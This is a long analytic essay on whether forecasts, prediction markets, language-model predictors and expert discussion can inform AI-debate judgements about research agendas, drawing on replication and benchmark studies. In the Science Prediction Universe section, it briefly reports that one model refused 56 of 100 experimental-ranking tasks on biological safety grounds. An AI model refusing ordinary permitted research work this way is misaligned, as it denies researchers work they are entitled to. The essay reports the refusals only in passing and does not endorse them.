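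Traders who think a share is cheap buy it, which pushes the price up until they no longer think so. The price is therefore roughly the group's estimate of the probability that the finding will replicate. Traders could always buy from or sell to a program called a market maker, which adjusted the price after each trade. Every trader started with $100. Spending $10 on one finding raised its price from 50 to about 55 cents, and spending the whole $100 raised it to 82 cents.

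Traders make money by correctly predicting whether a finding will replicate, whereas an AI debater earns its reward by persuading the judge. But a market can't pay out without a known outcome, and Dreber and colleagues settled their markets about five months after trading closed.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Three more projects used the same method. *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in Economics* (Camerer, Dreber and colleagues, 2016) covered 18 experiments from two leading journals. *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* (Camerer, Dreber and colleagues, 2018) covered 21, and *Predicting replication outcomes in the Many Labs 2 study* (Forsell, Viganola and colleagues, 2019) covered 24 psychology findings. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) combined all four projects. Participants also stated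 probabilities in a survey before trading, so the table compares market and survey forecasts from the same people. The last column gives the score from always predicting the more common outcome.

| Study | Findings | Replicated | Market correct | Survey correct | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreber and colleagues, 2015 | 41 | 16 | 29 (71%) | 23 of 40 (58%) | 25 (61%) |
| Camerer and colleagues, 2016 | 18 | 11 | 11 (61%) | 11 (61%) | 11 (61%) |
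| Camerer and colleagues, 2018 | 21 | 13 | 18 (86%) | 18 (86%) | 13 (62%) |
| Forsell and colleagues, 2019 | 24 | 11 | 18 (75%) | 16 (67%) | 13 (54%) |
| Gordon and colleagues, pooled | 103 | 50 | 75 (73%) | 68 (66%) | 53 (51%) |

The economics forecasts were no more accurate than predicting that every finding would replicate. Accuracy was highest in the two projects with the largest replications, perhaps because small replications sometimes miss real effects, which makes correct forecasts look wrong.

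Traders were too optimistic. The average price was 63 cents, but only 49% of the findings replicated. Their predictions of failure were much more reliable (28 of 31 correct) than their predictions of success (47 of 72 correct). In a debate, a low forecast would therefore be a good reason to distrust a result, but a high forecast would only modestly support it.

A more recent project had weaker results. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) covered classic findings in social psychology and decision-making. Market prices implied that 70% would replicate, but 57% did. The correlation between prices and outcomes was 0.43.

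### The SCORE programme

The largest test came from SCORE, a programme that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded to find faster ways of judging whether research is credible. Its 865 researchers drew on 3,900 social science papers (Center for Open Science, 2026, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*). In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 of those papers and succeeded with 55% of the claims.

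Two teams collected human forecasts of whether findings from 3,000 papers would replicate. Replication Markets used surveys and trading, and repliCATS used small discussion groups. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) compared both sets of forecasts with the results of 37 large replications. The markets had a median accuracy of 73% and the groups 68%, a difference of about two findings. The New York Times (2026) reported that experts were right about three-quarters of the time across 132 replications.

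Mody and colleagues also found that, given one finding that replicated and one that didn't, either team's forecasts would rank the one that replicated higher about 76% of the time. NIH reviewers' scores identified the more-cited of two grants about 54% of the time. The forecasters had an easier task, since they could read a finished paper and its statistics, but the gap suggests that experts can predict much better when the question is narrow and the evidence is already available.

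SCORE's AI systems were worse than its human participants at predicting which findings would replicate. In *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability*, Rajtmajer and colleagues (2026) built three systems to predict the experts' assessments. The systems' scores matched the general spread of the experts' scores moderately well, but didn't separate findings that replicated from those that failed. Because the systems used older techniques such as knowledge graphs and simulated markets, they are weak evidence about current language models. But the results illustrate a risk in using a model trained on human verdicts to judge debates, since it can learn what experts' judgements usually look like without learning what makes them accurate.

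### Markets, surveys and a one-line rule

Markets have only a small advantage over surveys. In the pooled data, markets were 73% accurate and surveys 66%, a difference that could easily be chance. Market prices had a smaller average error than survey forecasts (0.384 compared with 0.423), and this difference was statistically significant. But much of it came from how Gordon and colleagues averaged the survey answers, which pulled the forecasts towards the middle. When they instead used the share of people who thought a finding would replicate, the survey's error fell to 0.39.

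The original study's p-value predicted replication about as well as either the markets or the surveys. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect. Findings with an original p-value of 0.005 or lower replicated about 74% of the time, and the others about 28%. These rates imply that predicting success for the first group and failure for the second would have been right about 75 of the 103 findings, as many as the market. Replication Index's *Predicting Replication Outcomes* (2021), a reanalysis of the same data, also found this rule nearly as good as the market.

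The traders had information beyond the p-value. When they predicted that a finding would fail to replicate, they were right 90% of the time, compared with 72% for the rule, though they predicted failure for far fewer findings. But in the economics project, the original p-value and sample size tracked replication more closely than the experts' beliefs did.

Much of the useful information seems easy to find. Traders had links to the original papers, the replication plans and the size of effect each replication could detect. In the pooled data, 65% of the markets' total improvement in accuracy came in the first hour of trading. Alvaro de Menard, whose account appeared on the blog Statistical Modeling (2021), skimmed 2,578 papers for SCORE at about two and a half minutes each and finished first in six of the ten market rounds.

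Even people without a doctorate in psychology could predict replications fairly well. Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020), in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, asked 233 such people which of 27 findings would replicate. They were right 59% of the time, and 67% when they also learned how strong the original evidence was. Expertise didn't always help. When Dreber and colleagues gave more weight to people who said they knew a topic well, the survey's accuracy fell from 58% to 50%.

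Tests of AI debate on replication outcomes should therefore compare it with the p-value rule as well as with unaided judges. If a judge reaches 73% accuracy after a long debate, the debaters may only have pointed the judge to the paper's p-value.

### Did discussion help?

The repliCATS groups followed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each member of a small group first read the claim alone and gave a probability, with lower and upper bounds and written reasons. The members then saw one another's anonymous answers and discussed them with a facilitator. Each then gave a second private estimate, and the organisers combined these mathematically. Nobody had to agree with the group, which removed some of the pressure that reviewers face in a funding panel.

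In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023) tried the protocol on 25 claims with five groups of five people, mostly graduate students and early-career researchers in psychology. Participants spent about 15 minutes reading each claim and another 15 discussing it. Their average forecast was on the right side of 50% for 21 claims, or 84%. That figure may be slightly inflated because the replication results were already public. Wintle and colleagues left out claims that had received media attention, but some participants still mentioned knowing an outcome.

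After discussion, 254 of 625 individual forecasts became more accurate, 121 became less accurate and 250 stayed the same. The average Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, fell by 0.03. Participants' scores before the discussion ranged from 0.127 to 0.251, and answering 50% every time would score 0.25.

An improvement of that size can occur without any argument. Suppose three people give a finding a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of replicating. Their average Brier score is about 0.28, whether or not it replicates. If they see one another's estimates and all move to 50%, the score improves to 0.25. Wintle and colleagues had no comparison group that saw the estimates but skipped the discussion, so their experiment can't separate the effect of hearing other people's reasons from that of seeing their estimates.

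The written comments suggest that the reasons sometimes did matter. Most often, discussion corrected or clarified participants' understanding of what the study had done. One participant had missed a mismatch between the sample size and the reported statistics, and lowered an estimate from 70% to 50% after hearing about it. An AI debater could make such corrections well, because the judge can check them against the paper. Other participants deferred to someone who knew more about the topic, which is riskier when the one who knows more is a debater trying to win.

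Participants sometimes drew opposite conclusions from the same fact. Several thought a large effect made a finding more likely to replicate, while others thought the effect was too large to be real. A debater could argue for either reading, so the judge would need some record of which is usually right. Replication projects provide that record, but a judge of research agendas has nothing similar.

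In SCORE's larger comparison, the repliCATS groups ranked findings no better than the markets did, which gives little reason to prefer discussion to trading. Neither method is a debate, because nobody earned a reward for persuading the others. A fair test of debate would have one group of judges hear the debaters and another see only a summary of other judges' estimates. If both groups improved equally, the arguments would have added nothing. The *repliCATS-SCORE* dataset could help researchers plan such a test, because it contains estimates for 4,000 claims from before and after discussion, with written reasons.

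### What a forecast could settle in a debate about an agenda

Forecasting whether a finding will replicate differs from judging the value of a research agenda, because the original work is already done and the forecast gets a yes-or-no answer within months. Even that answer depends on how successful replication is defined. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%.

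Skill at forecasting replications in one field may not carry over to another. Wintle and colleagues describe a study of preclinical cancer research in which 73% of experts' forecasts favoured success for five experiments, none of which replicated. Forecasters who do well in psychology might do just as badly in AI safety.

But agendas build on published results, and forecasts can help a judge decide whether those results are sound. In the debate over the team-year, the case for interpretability relied partly on an experiment in which AI agents with the new tool outperformed the baselines. The laboratory could ask researchers outside both teams how likely that result is to replicate. The judge could then use their estimate instead of choosing between the debaters' descriptions of the experiment.

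A market could also help with correlated evidence. Suppose an agenda needs three findings to hold, and a share that pays $1 if a given finding replicates costs 80 cents for each of them. A fourth share could pay $1 only if all three replicated. It would be worth about 51 cents if the outcomes were independent, but up to 80 cents if the findings all replicated or failed together. A trader who noticed that the findings relied on the same assumption could profit from trading this share, and the judge could use its price to estimate how correlated the findings are, which the three separate prices don't show.

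Repeating an experiment would be better than forecasting whether it will replicate. Dreber and colleagues used their market prices to estimate how likely each hypothesis was to be true. The median probability was 56% after the original significant result, 98% after a successful replication and about 6% after a failed one. In AI research, repeating an experiment may take only days, so forecasts may be most useful for choosing which results to check. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, had social scientists trade on whether 41 studies would replicate, for a similar purpose.

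If the interpretability result replicated, the debater arguing for testing would have to drop only one objection. Even if the agents outperformed the baselines every time on the same model, the head of research would still not know whether the tool would work on next year's models.

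## Benchmarks: language models predicting results and the success of ideas

By late 2026, researchers had tested whether language models could predict results from a description of the work alone, a harder task than forecasting replications. The tests covered machine learning, laboratory science and social science, and the models usually beat chance and sometimes beat experts. In most tests, the models predicted which method would score higher or what an experiment would measure. A few tests used citations, a flawed proxy for importance, and none directly measured whether a question was worth asking.

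### Which machine-learning ideas will work?

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) used eight old machine-learning contests from the website Kaggle. They had three models propose 288 changes to working programs, half meant to improve the score and half meant to look sensible but lower it. The models then made the changes, and five models predicted each new score from the old program, the idea and the edited code.

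Claude Opus 5.5 did best, correctly predicting whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the ideas. Its predictions had an R² of 0.49, accounting for about half of the variation in the results. GPT-6 Astra reached 0.38 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 only 0.13. Bansal and colleagues estimated that the idea Opus 5.5 ranked highest would have about 70% of the best idea's advantage over an average one. But the model's R² varied widely between tasks, from 0.94 on detecting toxic comments to 0.39 on recognising dog breeds.

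The results came from new experiments, so they could not have been in any model's training data. But the contests are public, and the training data may include what worked in them. Bansal and colleagues also ran each idea only once, so some of the apparent errors may be due to noise in the results.

They report that every model underestimated large changes. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted about 1.2. But a laboratory sees the prediction first, so it needs to know how large the real improvement is, on average, for a given prediction. Dividing the R² of 0.49 by the fitted line's slope of 0.61 shows that when Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of one standard deviation, the real improvement averaged about 0.8. For Kimi K3 it was about 0.6. A laboratory should therefore discount the gains these models predict, even though the models also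 underestimate the largest gains.

The models were no more optimistic about their own ideas than about other models' ideas. That is encouraging for debate, but unlike debaters, these models had nothing to gain from optimism.

Two other studies compared methods from published papers. The larger, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026), collected 11,488 pairs of methods from public leaderboards and fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-8B, by training it further on examples of the task. The fine-tuned model picked the better method in 77.1% of test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, which had no such training. The fine-tuned model's accuracy fell to 71% when the two methods' scores were close.

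Mule and colleagues showed the model each pair twice, in both orders, and gave credit only if it was right both times. Guessing at random each time would score 25%. No idea appeared in both the training set and the test set, but the two sets covered the same years, so Qwen3-8B's pretraining data may have described some of the test methods. On a second test, with papers from 2024 onwards in other fields, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell to 46%, about the same as GPT-5's.

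Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) guarded against leakage more carefully in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. At least one method in each of their 1,585 test pairs appeared after June 2024, the training cutoff of their base model, GPT-4.1. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a search tool that returned only papers from before that date. The system reached 77% accuracy. Models without the fine-tuning scored around 50%, which Wen and colleagues describe as random guessing. But they asked each question with the two methods in both orders, so those models may have had some skill and lost points by changing their answers when the order changed.

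A system could do well on such a test by learning that papers usually report a win for their own new method. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that accuracy was about the same whether the newer or the older method had won. They also tested 289 other possible shortcuts and flagged 34, such as a tendency to favour complex or specialised ideas.

They then compared the system with 25 experts on 45 pairs in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle text. Five experts judged each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). Using only the best expert on each topic, chosen with hindsight, gave 27. The experts sided with their own majority 75% of the time, compared with 69% for five people tossing coins, so they seem to have had little shared knowledge of what would work.

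The hardest test used 33 comparisons from unpublished projects. The system was right on 21 (63.6%), and random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Like the models of Mule and colleagues, the system gave only a choice in each case, so neither study can show whether a model is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong.

In all three studies, the target was a method's score on a task already chosen. In the debate over the team-year, a system like this might predict which of two interpretability tools would do better on a given benchmark, but it has not been trained to judge whether the laboratory should work on interpretability at all.

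### Experiments in other sciences

Models are also far from reliable at predicting results in the laboratory sciences. In *Science Prediction Universe* (November 2026), Tu, Liu and colleagues gave AI agents up to eight hours to rank experimental conditions by their results, with web access and a graphics processor for simulations. One task listed 13 versions of a chemical reaction and asked which would yield the most. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one averages 0. Opus 5.5 had the best average on the 100 public tasks, 0.478, although it refused 56 of them on biological safety grounds. In a typical run, the agent put 64% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing.

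The public tasks came from published papers, so an agent might have found the answers online. Tu and colleagues removed identifying details, banned agents from using the source studies and recorded their searches. They also added 16 tasks based on unpublished experiments, and 12 of the 13 agent set-ups beat random ranking on those.

Two of the unpublished tasks used similar sets of battery electrolytes. Every set-up ranked the electrolytes almost perfectly by how well they conduct ions (scores of 0.89 to 0.95), but none could rank them by the range of voltages they withstand (−0.55 to 0.07). Good performance on one question may therefore not predict good performance on another, even within a narrow field.

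The agents' predictions matched one another more closely than they matched the measurements (0.52 compared with 0.33). One reason was that the agents tended to predict that results would rise or fall steadily with conditions such as temperature or concentration. These agents came from several companies, so debaters built on different companies' models may still make the same mistakes.

More thinking didn't help much either. GPT-6 Astra scored no higher at maximum effort than at medium effort, though it took nearly five times as long. Agents changed their first complete ranking in 317 runs, and on average the changes did as much harm as good. An opponent might give an agent better reasons to revise than it finds alone, but a debate experiment would have to show that.

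The agents also predicted their own scores poorly. In 63 reports they stated the score they expected, which was on average 0.20 higher than the actual score. The correlation between expected and actual scores was only 0.13, so a judge would learn almost nothing from the agents' predictions.

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in older models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. It tested them on 405 questions about physics, chemistry and biology experiments published after March 2025, with web search turned off so that they couldn't look up the answers. The models were right 14–26% of the time and human experts about 20%. Many questions required a number or a written answer, which is much harder to guess than one of two options.

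The experts were much better than the models at recognising which questions they could answer. Both groups rated how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. Experts were right about 5% of the time on the questions they rated least feasible and about 80% of the time on those they rated most feasible. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave, though it was higher on questions the experts had rated feasible. A head of research who can't predict a result may still be able to judge whether anyone could, and use that to decide which parts of a debate to settle by argument and which by experiment.

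Language models have had their best results in predicting social science experiments. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 to simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments that measured 469 effects. Its predictions were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), gives a correlation of 0.85 between the predicted and real effects. The correlation stayed high for studies that nobody had published or posted when GPT-4's training data ended, so recall of known results doesn't explain it. GPT-4 overestimated the size of effects, and it did less well on 15 very large studies, though still about as well as experts.

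GPT-4 was far weaker than the models that struggled with chemistry in 2026. Its success at predicting people's reactions is likely due to its training text, which contains an enormous amount about how people react to things. No comparable record exists for research agendas in AI safety.

### Ratings before and after the work

Predicting scores leaves out much of what makes a project good. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, came closer to judging whole projects. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea to carry out, from either a human expert or an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each researcher spent an average of 103 hours on the project and wrote a short paper. Reviewers had already rated the ideas, and other reviewers rated the finished projects, without knowing which came from the AI system. The table shows average ratings out of 10.

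| Rating | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four ratings. The AI ideas ended up with lower scores, but with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance. Researchers spent 94 hours on the AI ideas and 113 on the human ideas, though reviewers found both groups of projects equally faithful to the original ideas and equally well programmed.

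The first reviewers had mostly assumed that the methods would work. They rarely mentioned missing comparisons, running costs or whether a method would apply more widely, but reviewers who saw the experiments raised all three. Some AI ideas also included impressive plans that were too expensive to carry out. One proposed having native speakers and cultural experts rate a model's answers, and a reviewer praised this as a possible major contribution. The researcher replaced the human raters with an AI judge to save time and money, and a later reviewer listed the lack of human ratings as a weakness. Si and colleagues found six such cases, but leaving them out did not change the result.

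Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and the ideas were all about ways of prompting language models, so the size of the drop may not apply to current systems. The mostly weak correlations between reviewers' ratings before the work and the ratings after it are harder to dismiss. A judge who hears a debate about two proposals is in the same position as the reviewers who rated the ideas before the work.

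An opposing debater could have pointed out the unaffordable study and the missing comparisons before anyone began, but could not have known whether the method would work. Si and colleagues have released their data, so researchers could have new judges hear debates about the same ideas and check whether their ratings come closer to those given after the ideas were carried out.

### Models trained on citations

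In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to train AI to have research taste, which they define as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact. They define a paper's potential impact as the total number of citations it is expected to receive over all years. A judge comparing two papers is right when it picks the one with the higher expected total. In practice, they used the citations each paper had received so far.

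The training set contained 720,341 pairs of papers published up to 2024. The papers in each pair were matched by field and date, and one had many more citations. A model read both titles and abstracts, wrote out its reasoning and picked the one it expected to have more citations. It learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The best trained model was right on 82.7% of test pairs and on 83.1% of pairs from 2025, after the training period. Training also helped on papers published after the base model's release. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the first test without this training, so the main achievement was bringing a much smaller model up to that level.

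These accuracies are for finished papers, whose abstracts usually report how well a method worked. A judge of proposals can't know that. Leaving out pairs with similar citation counts also makes the task easier than most real choices. When Tong and colleagues controlled for authors, institutions and topics, training still raised accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points, so the model had learned more than which names and subjects attract citations.

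Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan criticised the use of abstracts for this reason in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026). They removed the results from descriptions of computer science papers and trained a model to place each idea in one of five levels of citations per year. The model chose the right level 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5. But the training and test papers both came from 2010 to 2024. A model trained on papers from 2013 can learn that deep learning was about to become popular, which a funder in 2013 could not have looked up. Neither team tested whether its model was less confident when it was more likely to be wrong.

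Tong and colleagues also used one of their judges to train a second model that proposes ideas. Three other language models chose its ideas over those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time. When the training was repeated with a judge that had never learned from citations, the figure was still 73.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from training with a model judge, whether or not that judge had learned from citations. Nobody carried out the ideas, and the results of Si and colleagues are a good reason not to call the ideas better until someone does.

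### Learning from outcomes without learning reasons

A debater has to give the judge reasons, but the most accurate predictors of AI research results were trained without written reasoning. GPT-4.1 reached 77.0% accuracy when Wen and colleagues trained it only on which method had won, but 48% when they trained it to write out its reasoning first. To create the reasoning for training, they had GPT-4.1 explain its predictions and kept the explanations that led to the right answer. Many of those explanations were probably wrong, because GPT-4.1 was often right by luck.

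Mule and colleagues had similar trouble training a model on explanations it hadn't written. Qwen3-8B reached only 37.5% accuracy after training on 170 explanations taken from papers. Training on explanations written by GPT-5 left it at about the level of guessing, even though the researchers had kept only explanations that reached the right answer. Accuracy recovered once they added reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for correct predictions whatever reasons it wrote. The table compares the resulting models on three tests, on each of which random guessing would score 25%.

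| How Mule and colleagues trained the model | Their own test | Other fields, 2024 onwards | Test set of Wen and colleagues | What its written reasons were like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes only | 77.1% | 45.7% | 63.4% | None |
| Rewards only | 72.7% | 46.0% | 65.9% | It stopped giving reasons, then repeated a few sentences |
| Explanations from papers, then rewards | 71.4% | 48.4% | 61.8% | Coherent |
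| The same, with a different reward calculation | 71.4% | 49.1% | 67.5% | Short and superficial |

Training on outcomes alone gave the best results on the original test, but some of the models that wrote reasons did slightly better on unfamiliar material. It is doubtful that the reasoning explains this, because the best model on both unfamiliar tests wrote some of the worst reasons. One such reason was that an idea was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates.

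A model can predict well without giving good reasons because this training rewards only the answer, so bad reasoning can persist if it doesn't make the answer worse. The useful clues may also be too many and too weak to list. A model that has seen thousands of results can combine small signs that a method will fail, as neonatal nurses combine small signs of an infection. Mule and colleagues add that researchers often understand why a method worked only after seeing the results, so the explanations in papers may not be ones that would have helped predict those results.

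Reasoning can still improve predictions. In Bansal and colleagues' work, the R² of Opus 5.5 rose from 0.35 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at its highest. Tong and colleagues' citation judges also wrote out their reasoning. But text that helps a model reach an answer may not be an argument that a judge can check.

A laboratory that relied only on debate could therefore lose accurate information. Suppose a predictor favours agenda A but can't explain why, while the debater for B has a plausible story. The judge would probably side with B. One remedy is to let debaters cite the prediction as evidence, along with the predictor's record. If the predictor had been right 77% of the time on similar questions, its choice would support odds of about 3 to 1 for A. If the 64% accuracy on unpublished ideas were the better guide, the odds would be less than 2 to 1. The debaters could then argue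 about which record applies, using evidence the judge can examine.

A model trained on outcomes could be used more directly in prover-estimator debate, as the estimator for claims about how experiments will turn out, because the estimator only has to give probabilities, not explain them. Those probabilities would need to be sensible, but the models tested by Tu and colleagues and by Sehwag and colleagues could barely distinguish their good predictions from their bad ones.

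## Expert-agreement studies: can research taste be put into arguments?

Experienced researchers, like models trained only on outcomes, may judge well without being able to give their reasons. If a researcher senses that an agenda will stall but can't say why, a debater can't use that knowledge and a judge can't check it.

### Teaching taste

Researchers believe they can teach some research taste. *Research Taste*, a topic page on the online forum LessWrong, defines taste as an intuition but also lists written guides to choosing projects. The AI safety fellowship MATS treats taste as something applicants can demonstrate in writing. According to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, about 394 applicants for its summer 2026 programme evaluated a hypothetical research direction and received grades from "below expectations" to "exceeds expectations". A good grade shows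 that an applicant can give reasons a grader likes, but not that the applicant will choose good projects.

Supervisors also give reasons when they steer students, and students can check some of them, such as that a dataset is too small or that another team has already tried the idea. But people can pass on taste without stating it. The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman reported in *Scientific Elite* (1977) that 48 of 92 American Nobel laureates had worked under older laureates. Many said they had learned a way of working and a sense of which problems mattered, more than a body of facts. Some of this pattern must come from talented students and famous laboratories choosing each other. The rest suggests that taste can be taught, though perhaps only through years of working together, which a debate can't reproduce.

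### Knowing more than one can tell

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the classic argument that some knowledge is hard to put into words. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he observed that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise a familiar face among thousands, for example, but can't say how. Polanyi applied the idea to research, arguing that a scientist who recognises a good problem senses that there is something to find before anyone can say what it is. This philosophical argument makes it plausible that taste is partly tacit, but it doesn't measure how much of it is.

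Harry Collins found evidence of tacit knowledge in the early 1970s, when he studied scientists who were trying to copy a new type of gas laser. None succeeded using written instructions alone. Everyone who succeeded had been in contact with people who had a working laser, and even contact was often not enough. Some of the missing knowledge later became explicit. For example, Collins described how one electrical lead had to be short, and early builders had kept it short without knowing that it mattered.

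Collins's study shows that experts can leave out something essential even when they are trying to help. A debate improves on written instructions because the judge can ask questions, but someone still has to know what to ask. The scientists in the study also knew when they had failed, because their lasers didn't work, but a head of research who misses an unstated reason against an agenda may not notice for years.

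Giving reasons can also make a choice worse. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking Too Much*, had students taste five strawberry jams that trained experts had already ranked. The ratings of students who only tasted the jams had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.11 for students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. A second experiment, in which students chose university courses, had similar results. Wilson and Schooler thought that analysing reasons drew people's attention to features that were easy to name, even if those features mattered little.

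The students were not experts, which limits how far the result applies to research. Wilson, Kraft and Dunn (1989) found that explaining an attitude was disruptive mainly for people who knew little about the subject. The effect is therefore a greater worry for a lay judge than for a head of research. In a debate, the judge also hears the debaters' reasons, which may be better than any the judge would invent.

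### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

TASTE tested whether AI safety researchers agree about proposals and whether discussion helps. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions, and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. For each question, four researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and rated their own confidence. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Reading and discussion together took about ten minutes per proposal.

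The two pairs never discussed the proposals with each other, so Baig and colleagues could measure how often researchers in one pair agreed with those in the other. Agreement between pairs is more informative than agreement within a pair, because two people may talk each other into the same mistake, as members of a grant panel can.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement with the other pair, before discussion | After discussion |
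|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues emphasise the rise in agreement from 53% at any confidence before discussion to 68% at strong confidence afterwards. That comparison combines the effects of discussion and of keeping only confident judgements. At any confidence, agreement fell slightly after discussion and was no better than chance. At strong confidence, it rose by nine percentage points, but there were only 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after, so a rise that size could easily be luck.

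Some evidence suggests that the conversation itself helped the confident researchers. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave only 57% agreement, but it should have worked as well as discussion if learning a partner's score were enough. The forecasting experiment by Wintle and colleagues had no such comparison, though the samples in TASTE are also small. Discussion may also have helped researchers recognise which of their opinions were well founded. Before discussion, strong confidence went with only slightly more agreement than weak confidence, but afterwards the gap was 22 points.

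Stronger evidence for small-group discussion comes from questions with known answers. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2018) asked a live audience of 5,180 people for facts such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone, then agreed on answers in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of all the individual answers. Groups could reason from facts their members already shared, and different groups made different mistakes, which partly cancelled out. Averaging would not remove a mistake that every group of AI safety researchers shared.

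### What the 77% measures

To build the final test, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores after discussion. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92 pairs in total. Scores from researchers in the other discussion pairs favoured the same proposal 77% of the time, and Baig and colleagues use this figure as their estimate of expert accuracy. When they counted only researchers who had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, but they could do this for only 50 pairs.

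The filter selects the clear cases, but a laboratory would rarely need a debate to choose between a proposal that scores 4 and one that scores 2. On the unfiltered choices, the researchers barely agreed. Two of the ten researchers also supplied the preferred answer for 65 of the 92 pairs, so a model's score depends heavily on how well it matches their taste. Baig and colleagues left out 24 further questions that four of the researchers had answered under a slightly different procedure. They judged those data worse because agreement was much lower, but excluding data for that reason can make agreement look higher than it would be on new proposals.

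The labels also record which projects experts prefer, and nobody has carried out the projects to see which ones work. In the nineteenth century, a judge who shared physicists' mistaken belief in the aether would have scored well on a test like this.

### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had Claude Fable 5 identify the main cause of each of 129 disagreements. The last column of the table gives an assessment of whether a debater could have settled the disagreement.

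| Main cause | Share | Could an argument settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Different empirical expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% | Rarely, though an experiment might |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% | Only if somebody fixes the weights |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Yes, by quoting it |
| One researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9% | Yes, by citing it |
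| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Only if the author can clarify it |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% | Often, if whoever asked the question explains it |
| Other | 19% | Unclear |

Misreadings and unfamiliarity with prior work account for 26% of the disagreements. A debater could settle most of these in a sentence, and the judge could check the answer in minutes. This would help because a laboratory can waste months on an idea that somebody has already tested.

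Empirical expectations and weights account for 44%. A researcher can change a colleague's expectation by citing a result the colleague didn't know. But two researchers who have read the same papers can still disagree about whether a technique will work on future models, because they have seen different approaches succeed and fail. Baig and colleagues recommend that future studies ask researchers only about their narrower areas of expertise, which might reduce such disagreements but wouldn't show whose expectation was right.

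In one recorded discussion, two researchers weighed simplicity and novelty differently when ranking proposals about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. One researcher preferred a project to check whether jailbreaks leave detectable traces, because it was the simplest first step. Her partner thought it lacked novelty and preferred another project. They understood each other's reasons by the end, but their rankings hardly changed.

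As in the team-year debate, agreeing on the facts doesn't settle such a dispute. Suppose both researchers give project A 8 out of 10 for importance and 4 for tractability, and give project B 5 and 8. A researcher who weights importance at 70% and tractability at 30% scores A at 6.8 and B at 5.9. One who weights them equally scores A at 6.0 and B at 6.5. More argument about the projects won't help, but a laboratory could announce its weights before the debate.

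These shares are rough. The AI model assigned one main cause to each disagreement, and many probably had several.

### How well models predicted the preferences

No model matched the researchers' estimated 77%. In the main results, Fable 5 did best with 60%, followed by Kimi K3 with 59%. Claude Opus 5 scored 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol 48%, about what guessing would give. The uncertainty is roughly ten points either way, so the order of the models means little. The researchers had also discussed the proposals with a partner, while each model worked alone. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer.

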